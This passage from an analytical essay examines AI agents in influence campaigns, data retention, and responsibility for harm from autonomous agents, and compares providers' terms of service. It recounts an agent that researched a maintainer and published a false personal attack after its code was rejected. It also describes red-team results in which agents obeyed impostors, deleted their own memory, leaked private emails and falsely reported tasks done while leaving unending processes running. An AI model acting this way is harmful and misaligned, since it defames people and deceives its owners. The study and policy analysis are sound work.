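That independence is doubtful. Tests of timing and wording may both wrongly flag a small charity's agent because it posts the same appeal in six languages every morning. Two detectors may also have learned from the same examples of past campaigns. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the innocent agents that the first had flagged, about 5,000 would remain, and only about 2 percent of the agents flagged by both tests would be covert. The tests can also miss the same covert agents, since an operator who avoids one test has probably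 thought about others.

Tests by different observers are more likely to be independent, because a provider examines prompts and a platform examines logins. But this advantage disappears if the platform's reviewer knows that the provider has flagged the account. The reviewer may then see an ordinary login pattern as confirmation, and the provider may count the platform's decision as a second piece of evidence.

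A good tip also helps by reducing the number of innocent agents to examine. If an investigator names a group of accounts and half of them are covert, about 99 percent of those flagged by the original test, with the same error rates, will be covert. This may be why tips from a specialist group or another company proved useful in the cases above. A detector suitable for checking a lead may therefore be unsuitable for searching everyone's accounts.

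Researchers often accept missing some campaigns to avoid accusing innocent people. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes a detector of AI-generated text that was right about 87 to 97 percent of the posts it flagged, in a validation set of about 2,000 samples. The researchers deliberately chose to make fewer false accusations, even though the detector would miss some AI-written posts. These percentages would be lower on a platform where AI text was rarer than in the samples.

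### The cost to private users

Longer retention would help investigators because campaigns can end before anyone examines them. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days, the record of the volunteer's first instruction would disappear about nine days after a three-week campaign ended. By the time a journalist published a story a month after the vote, most of the other records would be gone too.

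Olejnik recommends that platforms retain "conversation-level telemetry", which means posting times, reply chains, interactions between accounts, IP addresses and evidence of where content came from. Independent auditors could use this data to study behaviour over time. Olejnik adds that retention should comply with privacy law, which may greatly limit how long platforms can keep the data.

In the example of a million agents, a general retention rule would cover 9,999 innocent agents for every covert one. Their records could be unusually intimate. An assistant that manages an inbox sends the model private messages from friends, patients or clients who never agreed to use the service. Records of political work can also expose people who have done nothing wrong, including the volunteer and any voters who replied to the agent in private.

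The danger is greater where a government wants to identify its critics. Anthropic's report on influence operations also describes Chinese and Iranian actors who used Claude to monitor dissidents. Such actors could use a long archive of who spoke to whom if they stole it or forced a company to hand it over. Deleting records on schedule protects people from this, but it also destroys some evidence about real campaigns.

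Companies that share evidence of a campaign can help others detect it, but they can also spread mistakes. Anthropic gave other companies a sample of the French agency's fake sites and an identifier for the deployment that connected them, and Meta publishes indicators from its cases in an open repository. Outsiders can check a website address or a fake news brand without reading anyone's private conversations. If a company shared its users' prompts or login addresses instead, a single false alarm could lead several services to close an innocent person's accounts, with no obvious place to appeal.

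People can also abuse the reporting channels. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Chinese operators whose tactics included abusive reports against dissidents' social media accounts. An agent could send such reports in large numbers, and a company that acted on them without checking would help the campaign silence its targets.

The evidence supports sharing public indicators widely and keeping detailed records for accounts under investigation. It gives much less support to retaining everyone's conversations, because most successful cases started from a lead or a company's existing detection, and general searches produce many false alarms. Keeping records only for accounts under investigation will lose some evidence, particularly about campaigns that nobody suspects until after the vote.

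### What private hardware hides

When the person who launches a campaign runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the standing instruction, the drafts and the agent's notes about what worked stay on that computer. Olejnik, who ran persona tests on a powerful laptop, says outsiders can see little of such activity.

The agent has to reach its audience through a platform, which can see the accounts, when they post and the IP addresses they connect from, although a proxy may hide the launcher's own address. Outside investigators can compare the posts with those on other sites. The platform and investigators may be able to use this evidence to show that accounts are part of the same operation, and sometimes who controls them. But they cannot tell whether the launcher asked for attacks on candidate B or the agent chose them, unless someone obtains the computer or the launcher hands over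 the files.

Olejnik expected serious operators to avoid commercial models because providers can detect and stop them, and warned against expecting companies' threat reports to show much serious activity. Some state-linked groups still used Claude and ChatGPT, but the 2026 cases do not show how many others avoided commercial models, because a provider has no record of work done outside its service.

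OpenAI learned about part of one Chinese operation by accident. A user linked to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own systems. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models instead, OpenAI would have known only about the request that ChatGPT refused.

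## Responsibility for harm that nobody ordered

Most operators of the campaigns found on real platforms meant to deceive people, so it was clear whom to blame once investigators had identified them. The volunteer in the candidate A example meant only to build support. Blame is also hard to assign in a real case from February 2026, in which an agent published a personal attack on a software developer and the person who launched the agent denies asking for it. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether it is fair to blame anyone for such an act.

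### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review software. According to the proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the change would make one operation 24 to 36 percent faster.

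Shambaugh rejected the agent's code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human who understands any new code, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The post attributed the rejection to prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect a "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post under the rejected proposal, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

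GitHub's public records show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. Shambaugh places the attack eight hours into that period. Before the 59 hours ended, the agent also published an apology promising to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people", according to Gizmodo. The attack still stayed online. The person who launched the agent left it running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

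By an informal count, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He was better placed than most targets to limit the damage because he already knew how such agents worked, and he spent hours that same day drafting a public reply.

The episode was a single attack, not an influence campaign, although Shambaugh calls it an "autonomous influence operation". One agent, which openly identified itself as an AI, attacked one person over one rejected proposal. The case is still useful here because the agent was set up much like the one in the candidate A example. It had a standing instruction, a schedule and public accounts, and nobody read its posts before they appeared.

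### What the launcher had told the agent

Six days after the attack, the launcher published an anonymous account on the agent's blog. It described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's main job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the results. The launcher had told it to schedule its own reminders and to blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the launcher usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

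The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the launcher's personal data. The launcher also switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. One provider's model might have processed Shambaugh's rejection and another's written the attack, but outsiders don't know which model wrote it.

The agent's personality file, which Shambaugh reproduces in full, contains the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Its "only real rule" is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training and no instruction to attack anyone.

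It is unclear who wrote parts of the agent's file. OpenClaw's default version already encourages an agent to have opinions and be resourceful, and allows it to edit the file. The misspelt line about a god looks human, while other lines read like a language model's work. The launcher could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The file required the agent to report changes, so if the agent added these lines, either it failed to report them or the launcher missed the report.

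Some of the changes may have come from Moltbook, a social site for AI agents where this agent had spent time early on. According to Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, agents that joined were told to fetch a file from the site every four hours and follow any instructions in it. The agent's profile page, *About MJ Rathbun*, also lists an aim well beyond fixing bugs, which is to earn cryptocurrency to pay for its own further development.

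### Did someone order the attack?

The launcher denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without such an order, a 20 percent chance that the launcher directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are one man's estimates, though he has studied the evidence closely and sets out what counts against his own view.

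The agent researched and published two long posts faster than a person could have done by hand, and their style differs sharply from the launcher's. This is good evidence that software wrote them, but much weaker evidence of who had the idea, because a launcher could have typed "hit back at him" and left the rest to the agent. Willison points out that it is trivial to prompt an agent into such behaviour while keeping full control of it. The 59 hours of regular activity are also weak evidence of whose idea it was, since a private message to the agent would leave no trace on GitHub.

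There were other reasons for suspicion at the time. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook turned out to be fake, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of the site's activity. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in the same month and found that they rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to. The agents seldom scheduled tasks for themselves unless their owner directed them to. The Rathbun launcher claims to have given that direction, so the finding is compatible with the denial.

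The launcher's messages to the agent and the edit history of the personality file could probably show whether the launcher's denial is true, but nobody can demand these records from a person whose name is unknown. The denial therefore remains unconfirmed, and the rest of this discussion is about who would be responsible if it were true.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for acts of a machine that no human can fairly be blamed for. His argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the widely accepted condition that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

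Ordinary machines meet this condition because the operating manual describes how they will behave, so an operator who switches one on has control and accepts responsibility. A person who burns down the house with a candle that works as described is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that learns during use breaks this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on surroundings that neither the maker nor the operator could predict. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually minimise waiting times overall. But the lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and nobody could have foreseen this one.

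Software agents put more distance between creators and their machines, since they act where their creators cannot see them and a fault may come to light much later. People cannot always supervise a machine effectively, because it may have better information than its supervisor, work too fast to follow, or cost too much to supervise. Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines. He concludes that for a growing class of actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

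MJ Rathbun fits parts of this description well. The agent's instructions may have changed during use, and it published the attack where the launcher was not looking. But Matthias worried about learning machines partly because nobody can read what a neural network has learned, whereas people can inspect and correct rules stored as explicit statements. An OpenClaw agent's model is opaque, but anyone with access to its personality file can read "Don't stand down" and delete it. The launcher could not have deduced the attack on Shambaugh from that line, but had a means of control that the lift's manufacturer lacked.

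The launcher could also have supervised the agent, but had set it up to act without approval. The launcher could have checked all the information the agent had about Shambaugh, and reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes.

### Launching the agent as a choice

People who launch an agent may be unable to predict what it will do, but they still decide whether to launch it, which accounts it can use, and what limits it has. On this view, they are responsible for taking the risk, much as a drunk driver is responsible without knowing whom the car will hit.

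Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without warning of their dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. He also rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts perform well does not guarantee that a particular one will.

But a person can be responsible for a risk without that guarantee. Suppose each run of the volunteer's agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of producing a false accusation. The volunteer cannot predict which run will produce one, but the chance of at least one over the 1,008 runs before the vote is 1 − 0.999^1008, or about 64 percent. The rate is invented, but the example shows that an act can be likely over a campaign even when nobody can foresee its details.

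Matthias's claim that society needs such machines is also much weaker here. He was thinking of tasks like diagnosing lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, where people are also harmed if the machine isn't used. Nobody would have suffered much if MJ Rathbun had waited for approval before blogging about a named person, and the same is true of an agent that posts about candidate B. When there is an easy, safer way to do the job, a launcher can't excuse the risk by pointing to the benefits of the technology.

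The person who launched Rathbun evidently thought about some of the risks, because they ran the agent on an isolated machine with separate accounts to keep it away from their own data. Shambaugh and the other maintainers had no comparable protection. Precautions that protected only the launcher are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could have expected trouble.

This reply to Matthias has limits. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of such an attack outside a laboratory, so the launcher had less warning than anyone who does the same thing today. Responsibility for the risk also differs from responsibility for the attack. Another person might have launched an agent with the same file and caused no harm. The two launchers would be equally careless, but only one would have harm to repair. And if the decision to launch were all that mattered, someone who had set strict limits would be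 as much to blame as someone who had set none.

### Many hands

Others besides the launcher contributed to the attack. OpenClaw's developers supplied a default file that an agent could rewrite. Someone's model wrote the post, even though the personality file contains no jailbreak. Moltbook may have affected the instructions, and GitHub gave the agent an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems. But several parties can be responsible for the same harm, each for what it controlled.

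Sharing responsibility in this way corrects Matthias's assumption that responsibility requires one person with enough control over the outcome. A model provider can answer for how readily its model writes attacks on private individuals, and the software's developers can answer for letting an agent edit its own limits. Neither needed to foresee the dispute over matplotlib. Their responsibility does not reduce that of the person who launched the agent, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided.

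Each party's share of responsibility depends on what it could know, and in this case the launcher had limited what the providers could know. A provider that received only one part of the agent's work had less chance to notice a problem, and a launcher who arranges this cannot complain that the provider should have stepped in.

Sharing responsibility works less well when each party's contribution is small and reasonable. A developer may publish flexible software with a warning, a provider may train its model to refuse most abuse, and the person who launches the agent may write sensible instructions, yet the agent still publishes something false about a stranger. None of these parties did anything wrong, so there is no fault to divide among them. Sharing can also leave the target worse off, because each party can pass the complaint on to the next, the "many hands" problem that Cooper and colleagues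 describe.

### Supervision after launch

A launcher still has control after the agent starts, because they can read its posts, change its instructions or switch it off. Each day they leave it running is another decision. Matthias's argument is therefore weakest for harm that continues after the launcher has heard about it.

In the Rathbun case, the agent sent its launcher messages about the negative reaction to its post, and by their own account the launcher answered only, "you should act more professional". The launcher could have taken the post down and suspended the agent while they found out what had happened. If the agent ran at OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, it ran 288 more times in the six days after the attack.

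One defence of the launcher, posted as a comment from the agent's own GitHub account, is that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but a launcher can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt. This is false. A launcher can stop the machine, cancel the agent's access to its accounts or require approval for every post. These powers give a launcher much more complete control than an employer has over staff.

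Supervision after launch cannot prevent the first harm if nobody reviews posts before publication. Even a launcher who checked the blog every evening could have found the attack only after Shambaugh and others had read it. Almost nobody could meet a duty to watch an agent constantly, which is partly why limits set before launch matter as much as checks afterwards.

The Rathbun case is therefore poor evidence for a responsibility gap. If the denial is true, the launcher did not order the attack but is still to blame for publishing without review and for leaving the agent running once they knew about the attack. The case is much better evidence of an accountability gap. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The person apologizing chose what to disclose, faced no further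 questions and suffered no consequences under their own name.

Another AI error in the same week had a different outcome. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included quotations from Shambaugh that its reporter's AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter publicly apologised and took responsibility. Nobody at Ars Technica had ordered false quotations either, but readers knew which organisation to complain to, and it had a reputation to lose. Shambaugh draws on this contrast when he calls for rules that make an agent's owner traceable.

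### Three launchers who remain in control

Suppose a launcher tells the agent to invent a dozen neighbours who support candidate A. The agent chooses their names, jobs and opinions, and the launcher may never read any of them. There is no responsibility gap, because the launcher intended the deception and left only the details open. The operator of the Bangladeshi news pipeline was in the same position with the stories that Claude invented. If the agent had one of the neighbours accuse candidate B of a crime, the launcher could say that nobody had asked for that. The excuse is weak, because someone who orders fake supporters for one candidate can expect them to make false claims about the other.

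A volunteer who types "build support for candidate A until the vote" and stops checking did not intend any deception, and it would be unfair to blame them as if they had. But attacks on an opponent are a familiar way to win votes, and the volunteer gave the agent the means to publish attacks without forbidding it to do so. They are responsible for that carelessness and for the attacks, which were a foreseeable result. Their responsibility grows if they see the agent posing as a neighbour who doesn't exist and do nothing.

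Judging by their own account, the person who launched Rathbun is in a similar position to the volunteer, but somewhat more responsible. Forgetting to check is an omission, while telling an agent "you respond, dont ask me" removes a check that was already working, so the person who does so has less excuse for what they later fail to notice.

Another launcher prohibits new accounts and any statement about B's private life, reviews a random sample of posts every day, and keeps the instructions in a file that the agent can't edit. In the second week, the agent misreads a news story and wrongly accuses B of taking a bribe. The launcher finds the post that evening, deletes it, publishes a correction and stops the agent. It is difficult to say what they should have done differently, other than read every post in advance or not use an agent.

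This is the closest of the cases to Matthias's gap. One could argue that an agent should never publish claims about named people without approval, and that the launcher was therefore careless after all. That rule is reasonable for accusations of crime, but applying it to every sentence that mentions an opponent would rule out most political work by agents. Whether to accept that loss is more a question about policy than about this launcher's character.

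Even if the launcher is blameless, somebody has to bear the harm caused by the mistake. Matthias observes that when an accident is no one's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. In this example, however, the launcher chose to use the agent and stood to gain from it, while candidate B had no say in the matter. It seems fairer to ask the launcher to explain what happened and put it right than to leave B with the damage. The launcher may reasonably feel unlucky, but an obligation to repair the harm doesn't imply blame. People accept similar obligations when their well-trained dog breaks a neighbour's fence. Whether the law imposes such an obligation on the launcher is a separate question.

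A responsibility gap does not have to produce an accountability gap, as long as someone can identify the launcher and the launcher can stop the agent. A careful launcher's records help with both, since they show what the agent was allowed to do and how quickly somebody intervened.

### When someone else controls the agent

All of this assumes that the agent works for the person who launched it. To test that assumption, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 on isolated virtual machines, with persistent memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

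The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, unless the requests looked obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another agent refused to disclose a social security number when asked for it directly, but sent the whole email that contained it.

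One of the researchers then took almost complete control of an agent by changing their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name as genuine. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and character, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access.

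Such requests can also have effects that outlast the conversation. When someone other than the owner asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. A stranger who wanted political posts might likewise need only one conversation to keep the owner's machine producing them at the owner's expense.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Their setup also made failures more likely. They deliberately gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which OpenClaw's security guidance warns against, and the agents had unrestricted command-line access to their own machines. People started most of the agents' actions. Nobody tried to make an agent campaign politically, and newer models may be harder to fool. The study is good evidence that a launcher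 can lose control of an agent through ordinary conversation, but weak evidence about how often this happens with influence agents.

When an outsider takes over candidate A's agent and uses it to spread lies about B, the outsider is in effect the new launcher and is responsible for those lies. The volunteer may share that responsibility if they left the agent open to instructions from strangers. A clear example is connecting it to a site whose instructions it fetches and follows every four hours, because whoever controls the site could redirect every connected agent. A volunteer who followed the security guidance but lost control to a skilled attacker has not been careless in this way.

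The volunteer keeps the duty to stop the agent for as long as they are able to. In another of the study's cases, a researcher spent more than an hour pressuring an agent into several concessions, including a promise to leave the Discord server. The owner reversed that promise with one message. A message may not be enough after a full takeover, but someone who still controls the machine can switch it off.

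A volunteer who ordered the lies could also falsely claim that an intruder had taken over the agent, since the posts come from the volunteer's accounts either way. An innocent volunteer might have no evidence of a real takeover, because an intruder can have the agent delete its own memory, as the impostor in the experiment did. An unalterable log kept outside the agent would help distinguish a real takeover from a false claim.

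## What the terms of service say about agents

Philosophers disagree about who is to blame when an agent causes harm that nobody ordered, but the contracts that launchers accept are much clearer. Model companies and platforms generally make the user responsible for an agent, and some expressly include acts the user did not intend. A company can enforce these terms within a day by closing an account, without going to court. However, the terms are agreements between a company and its users, so they do little to help someone like candidate B, whom another person's agent attacks.

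### Who answers for the agent

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a clause specifically for agents, which requires users to ensure that the agents they "build or deploy" follow the policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. If the volunteer's agent attacks candidate B in a way that breaks the policy, the volunteer is in breach. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents.

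Individual subscribers also accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which make them responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf. They acknowledge that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Separate commercial terms cover anyone whose software calls the model with an access key, but the usage policy applies to both groups.

Google's wording is the most explicit. *Gemini Enterprise* (2025), a set of terms for a business product that Google has since replaced, made customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising their agents and "for all actions they perform". Google's terms for Antigravity, its programming tool, use similar language and cover agents that act "in a supervised or autonomous manner". According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its list of prohibited uses to AI agents in October 2026.

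OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no separate clause on agents. OpenAI says it holds people accountable for inappropriate use of its services, which presumably includes use through an agent.

Under X's *Automation rules* (2026), the account holder is "ultimately responsible" for what the account does and for any application connected to it. A supporter who merely let a consultant's agent post from their account could therefore be responsible for that agent.

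The companies accept few duties in return. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty and care for AI agents, examined the terms of four consumer products. It found that none of the companies had voluntarily accepted such duties, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

OpenClaw's developers are in a different position because their software is open source. The project's creator handed it to an open-source foundation, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries. Open-source licences ordinarily let anyone run a program for any purpose and disclaim liability for the results. The developers who chose the agent's default settings therefore have no user accounts to close and usually no contractual grounds to object to a campaign.

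### When a campaign breaks the rules

One model company may allow the volunteer's instruction while another prohibits it. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to all users, not only official campaigns. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to run an agent that interacts with voters. Messages tailored to particular voters are prohibited even if a person reviews each one. The volunteer's agent would therefore break OpenAI's rules soon after it started, even if it posted under the volunteer's own name.

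Anthropic also had a broad ban on campaigning until September 2025, when its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Under the current policy, users may not invent people or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from, how many people agree with it, or whether they are dealing with a human. They also may not hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence public opinion. If the volunteer's agent ran on Claude, it could post openly for two weeks without breaking these rules, but it would break them if it then invented a neighbour to mislead people.

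Anthropic's policy also prohibits spreading content through outlets that appear independent but aren't, as the French agency did with its news sites. A separate clause prohibits marketing or selling deceptive campaigns as a service.

OpenAI says it limits campaigning to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Its rule is easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the company does not have to find out who controls the accounts that publish the messages. However, the rule excludes honest volunteers along with covert operators. Anthropic's rule targets the actual harm more closely, but a provider often lacks the information to apply it.

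Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is harder to apply to someone who launches an agent without intending to deceive. It bans deceptive actions in general terms, but its more specific bans on impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI content as purely human work apply only when the purpose is "to deceive". A volunteer whose agent invented neighbours without being asked could argue that they had no such purpose.

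An agent can break platform rules without publishing anything false. X prohibits automated likes, automated posts about trending topics, and unsolicited replies to strangers. It also prohibits posting substantially similar messages from several accounts. X's *Authenticity* (2025) more broadly requires accounts to be genuine and transparent about their source, identity and popularity.

Breaking a platform's rules can also breach the terms of the company that supplies the model. Anthropic forbids users to circumvent the terms of other services, and its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists managing multiple accounts to evade detection as an example. In principle, the volunteer could also lose access to Claude for running a dozen fake neighbours on X, but only if Anthropic learned about them.

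### Disclosure and supervision

X has the strictest disclosure rules. Its guidance for developers requires an automated account that uses its API, the official interface for programs, to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in the profile and link to an account that a person manages. The link is there "to let everyone know who's managing it", according to X's *About automated account labels*. An agent that uses AI to reply to people also needs X's written approval in advance. Someone who launched an agent and followed these rules would be easy to contact, although the linked account might still use a pseudonym.

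Anthropic requires agents that communicate directly with the public to disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. This rule suits customer-service chats better than social platforms, where a reader may see only one reply. A business that used Claude and followed OpenClaw's sample rule never to identify as AI could easily breach it. Google prohibits users from deceptively claiming that a human alone made AI-generated content, but does not require them to disclose that AI was used. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation in its usage policies, but has no general requirement to disclose AI.

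The rules on supervision are much less specific. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, credit and employment, but not politics. It also requires someone to be able to stop potentially dangerous equipment at any time, and the equipment must stop or enter a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. There is no equivalent rule for an agent that publishes posts.

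Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users that their supervision is "important" for preventing unintended and potentially harmful actions, but it doesn't set a schedule. X advises developers to make sure their applications work well and to confirm that this "remains the case over time". Someone who launched an agent and checked it once in three weeks would struggle to call that good supervision, but could point out that neither company had asked for more frequent checks.

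| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026; consumer terms October 2025 | November 2026 | General policy December 2024; business terms December 2025, since replaced | April 2026 |
| Who answers for an agent | The user who builds or deploys it | The user; no separate agent clause | The business customer, "solely" | The account holder |
| Covert influence | Banned in detail | Banned, as is open campaigning at scale | Deception banned | Inauthentic accounts banned |
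| Disclosure of AI or automation | Required when agents communicate directly with the public | No general duty | No deceptive claim that content is purely human | Label, operator's name and linked account |
| Supervision | Human review in eleven high-risk areas | Human review of high-stakes actions | Required in the business terms, with no schedule | Developers advised to check over time |
| Breach | Warning, limits, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties | Notice, then restrictions for repeated violations | Less visibility in search, or suspension |

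### Moltbook's change of terms

The January 2026 terms of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, made agents responsible for the content they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. Meta bought the site in March, and Moltbook revised the terms a few days later, as Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider. Under the revised terms, AI agents have no legal rights, and users are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, regardless of whether the agents acted autonomously or as the users intended.

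Moltbook's earlier terms made an agent responsible for its posts, which left nobody to answer for them, because an agent cannot pay compensation or appear before a court. Since the change, an owner can no longer cite the terms to argue that the agent was to blame.

But the January terms also gave owners a specific task, monitoring their agents. The new rule makes owners solely responsible, which covers more situations but gives them less guidance. An owner who reads every post and one who never looks are equally responsible when something goes wrong. The rule may encourage owners to pay attention, but it doesn't specify how often to check or what to do when they find a problem.

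The word "solely" is also hard to defend when the platform helps direct the agents, as Moltbook did with the instruction file they fetched every four hours. If a change to that file caused thousands of agents to post abuse, their owners would be responsible under the new terms for something the site had started.

Moltbook's new terms make clear that it will hold users responsible for their AI agents' actions. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, a news article, says this establishes a clear accountability model. However, the terms do not require users to explain anything to people their agents harm, and they are of little use if nobody can find the user. The person who launched MJ Rathbun, an agent that had spent time on Moltbook, remained anonymous. The new terms also would not have covered MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which appeared on the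 agent's own blog.

### Whom a contract binds

Suppose the volunteer's agent falsely claims on X that candidate B took a bribe. The volunteer may have broken agreements with both the model provider and X, and either company could close the volunteer's account. Candidate B ordinarily could not enforce those agreements, because B is not a party to them.

Companies can write contracts that protect outsiders when they want to. Anthropic's consumer terms name its suppliers and licensors as "intended third party beneficiaries" of the clauses that limit liability. The terms give no comparable rights to people harmed by a user's agent.

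The consumer terms also require users to cover Anthropic's losses if their use of Claude leads to a claim against the company. If candidate B sued Anthropic over the false post, the volunteer might have to reimburse Anthropic, but this requirement would not give candidate B a new legal claim. The terms also limit what Anthropic owes a user to $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. That cap would not bind candidate B, who never agreed to it.

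A client can commission a campaign without agreeing to any terms of service. The donor who pays a consultant to campaign for candidate A may have no account with the model provider or the platform. Anthropic could ban the consultant for selling a deceptive campaign, but it has no agreement with the donor to enforce. Google's business terms made the administrator of a team liable for everything its members did, which would cover a manager at the consultant's firm but not an outside donor.

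Even a well-written contract is hard to enforce against someone whose name is unknown. Anthropic requires consumers to give correct account information, but if someone who launches an agent also breaks that rule, the company still doesn't know who they are. OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, but replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring in November 2022, according to the change log of its usage policies. OpenAI might have learned from registration what an agent was for before it started, though a dishonest developer could have lied on the form.

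### Bans and spare accounts

Companies usually punish breaches by restricting or closing accounts. Anthropic can end a consumer's access without notice if it believes they have broken its terms. Google acts more gradually under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their accounts after repeated ones. Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy provides for removing the fake accounts, Pages and Groups in an operation. If operators have taken over a genuine community, Meta may remove them and leave the other members alone.

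A ban can end a volunteer's campaign run from one account, but it has less effect on a launcher with many accounts. Suppose an agent runs ten accounts and the platform has a 10 percent chance of banning each one on any day. Without replacements, about one would remain after 21 days. If the launcher added one new account a day, the number would stay at about ten on average, and the campaign could publish almost as much as before. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news pipeline took a similar approach with a model provider, rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

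Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through another account and prohibits users from automating account creation. To enforce either rule, it has to recognise that a new account belongs to the same person as an earlier one. A ban therefore works better when a company can find connected accounts and remove them together, as Meta tries to do.

X told British lawmakers that it had suspended about 800 million accounts in 12 months for spam and manipulation, according to TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam*. In July 2026 it removed another 42,000 in a campaign against AI chatbots, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Neither figure shows how many people ran the accounts or how many of them came back.

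Some of X's newer measures do not depend on users obeying the rules. In February 2026, X began blocking replies sent through its API unless the original poster had mentioned or quoted the replying account, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. This stops many unwanted replies without X having to identify whoever launched the agent. But the block applies only to programs that use the API. For other kinds of automation, X still relies on prohibiting them and may permanently suspend those who use them.

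X later added a test of whether a person runs a suspicious profile (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). The test may expose unattended accounts, but it would not show who wrote an agent's instructions or whether the person who passed the test had read the agent's posts.

Fast enforcement also harms innocent users. In March 2026, X's spam filter wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), X's head of product said the company had reinstated 99 percent of them, but users had complained of vague notices and instant rejections of their appeals. A ban shortly before an election could silence an honest campaign with too little time left for an appeal to help.

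### The case for contractual rules

Even with these weaknesses, terms of service let companies act without answering the hardest questions about responsibility. X can suspend the volunteer's false neighbours without establishing whether the volunteer asked for them or the agent created them unprompted, because inauthentic accounts break the rules either way. This helps in a long campaign because an investigation into who intended what could easily outlast the election.

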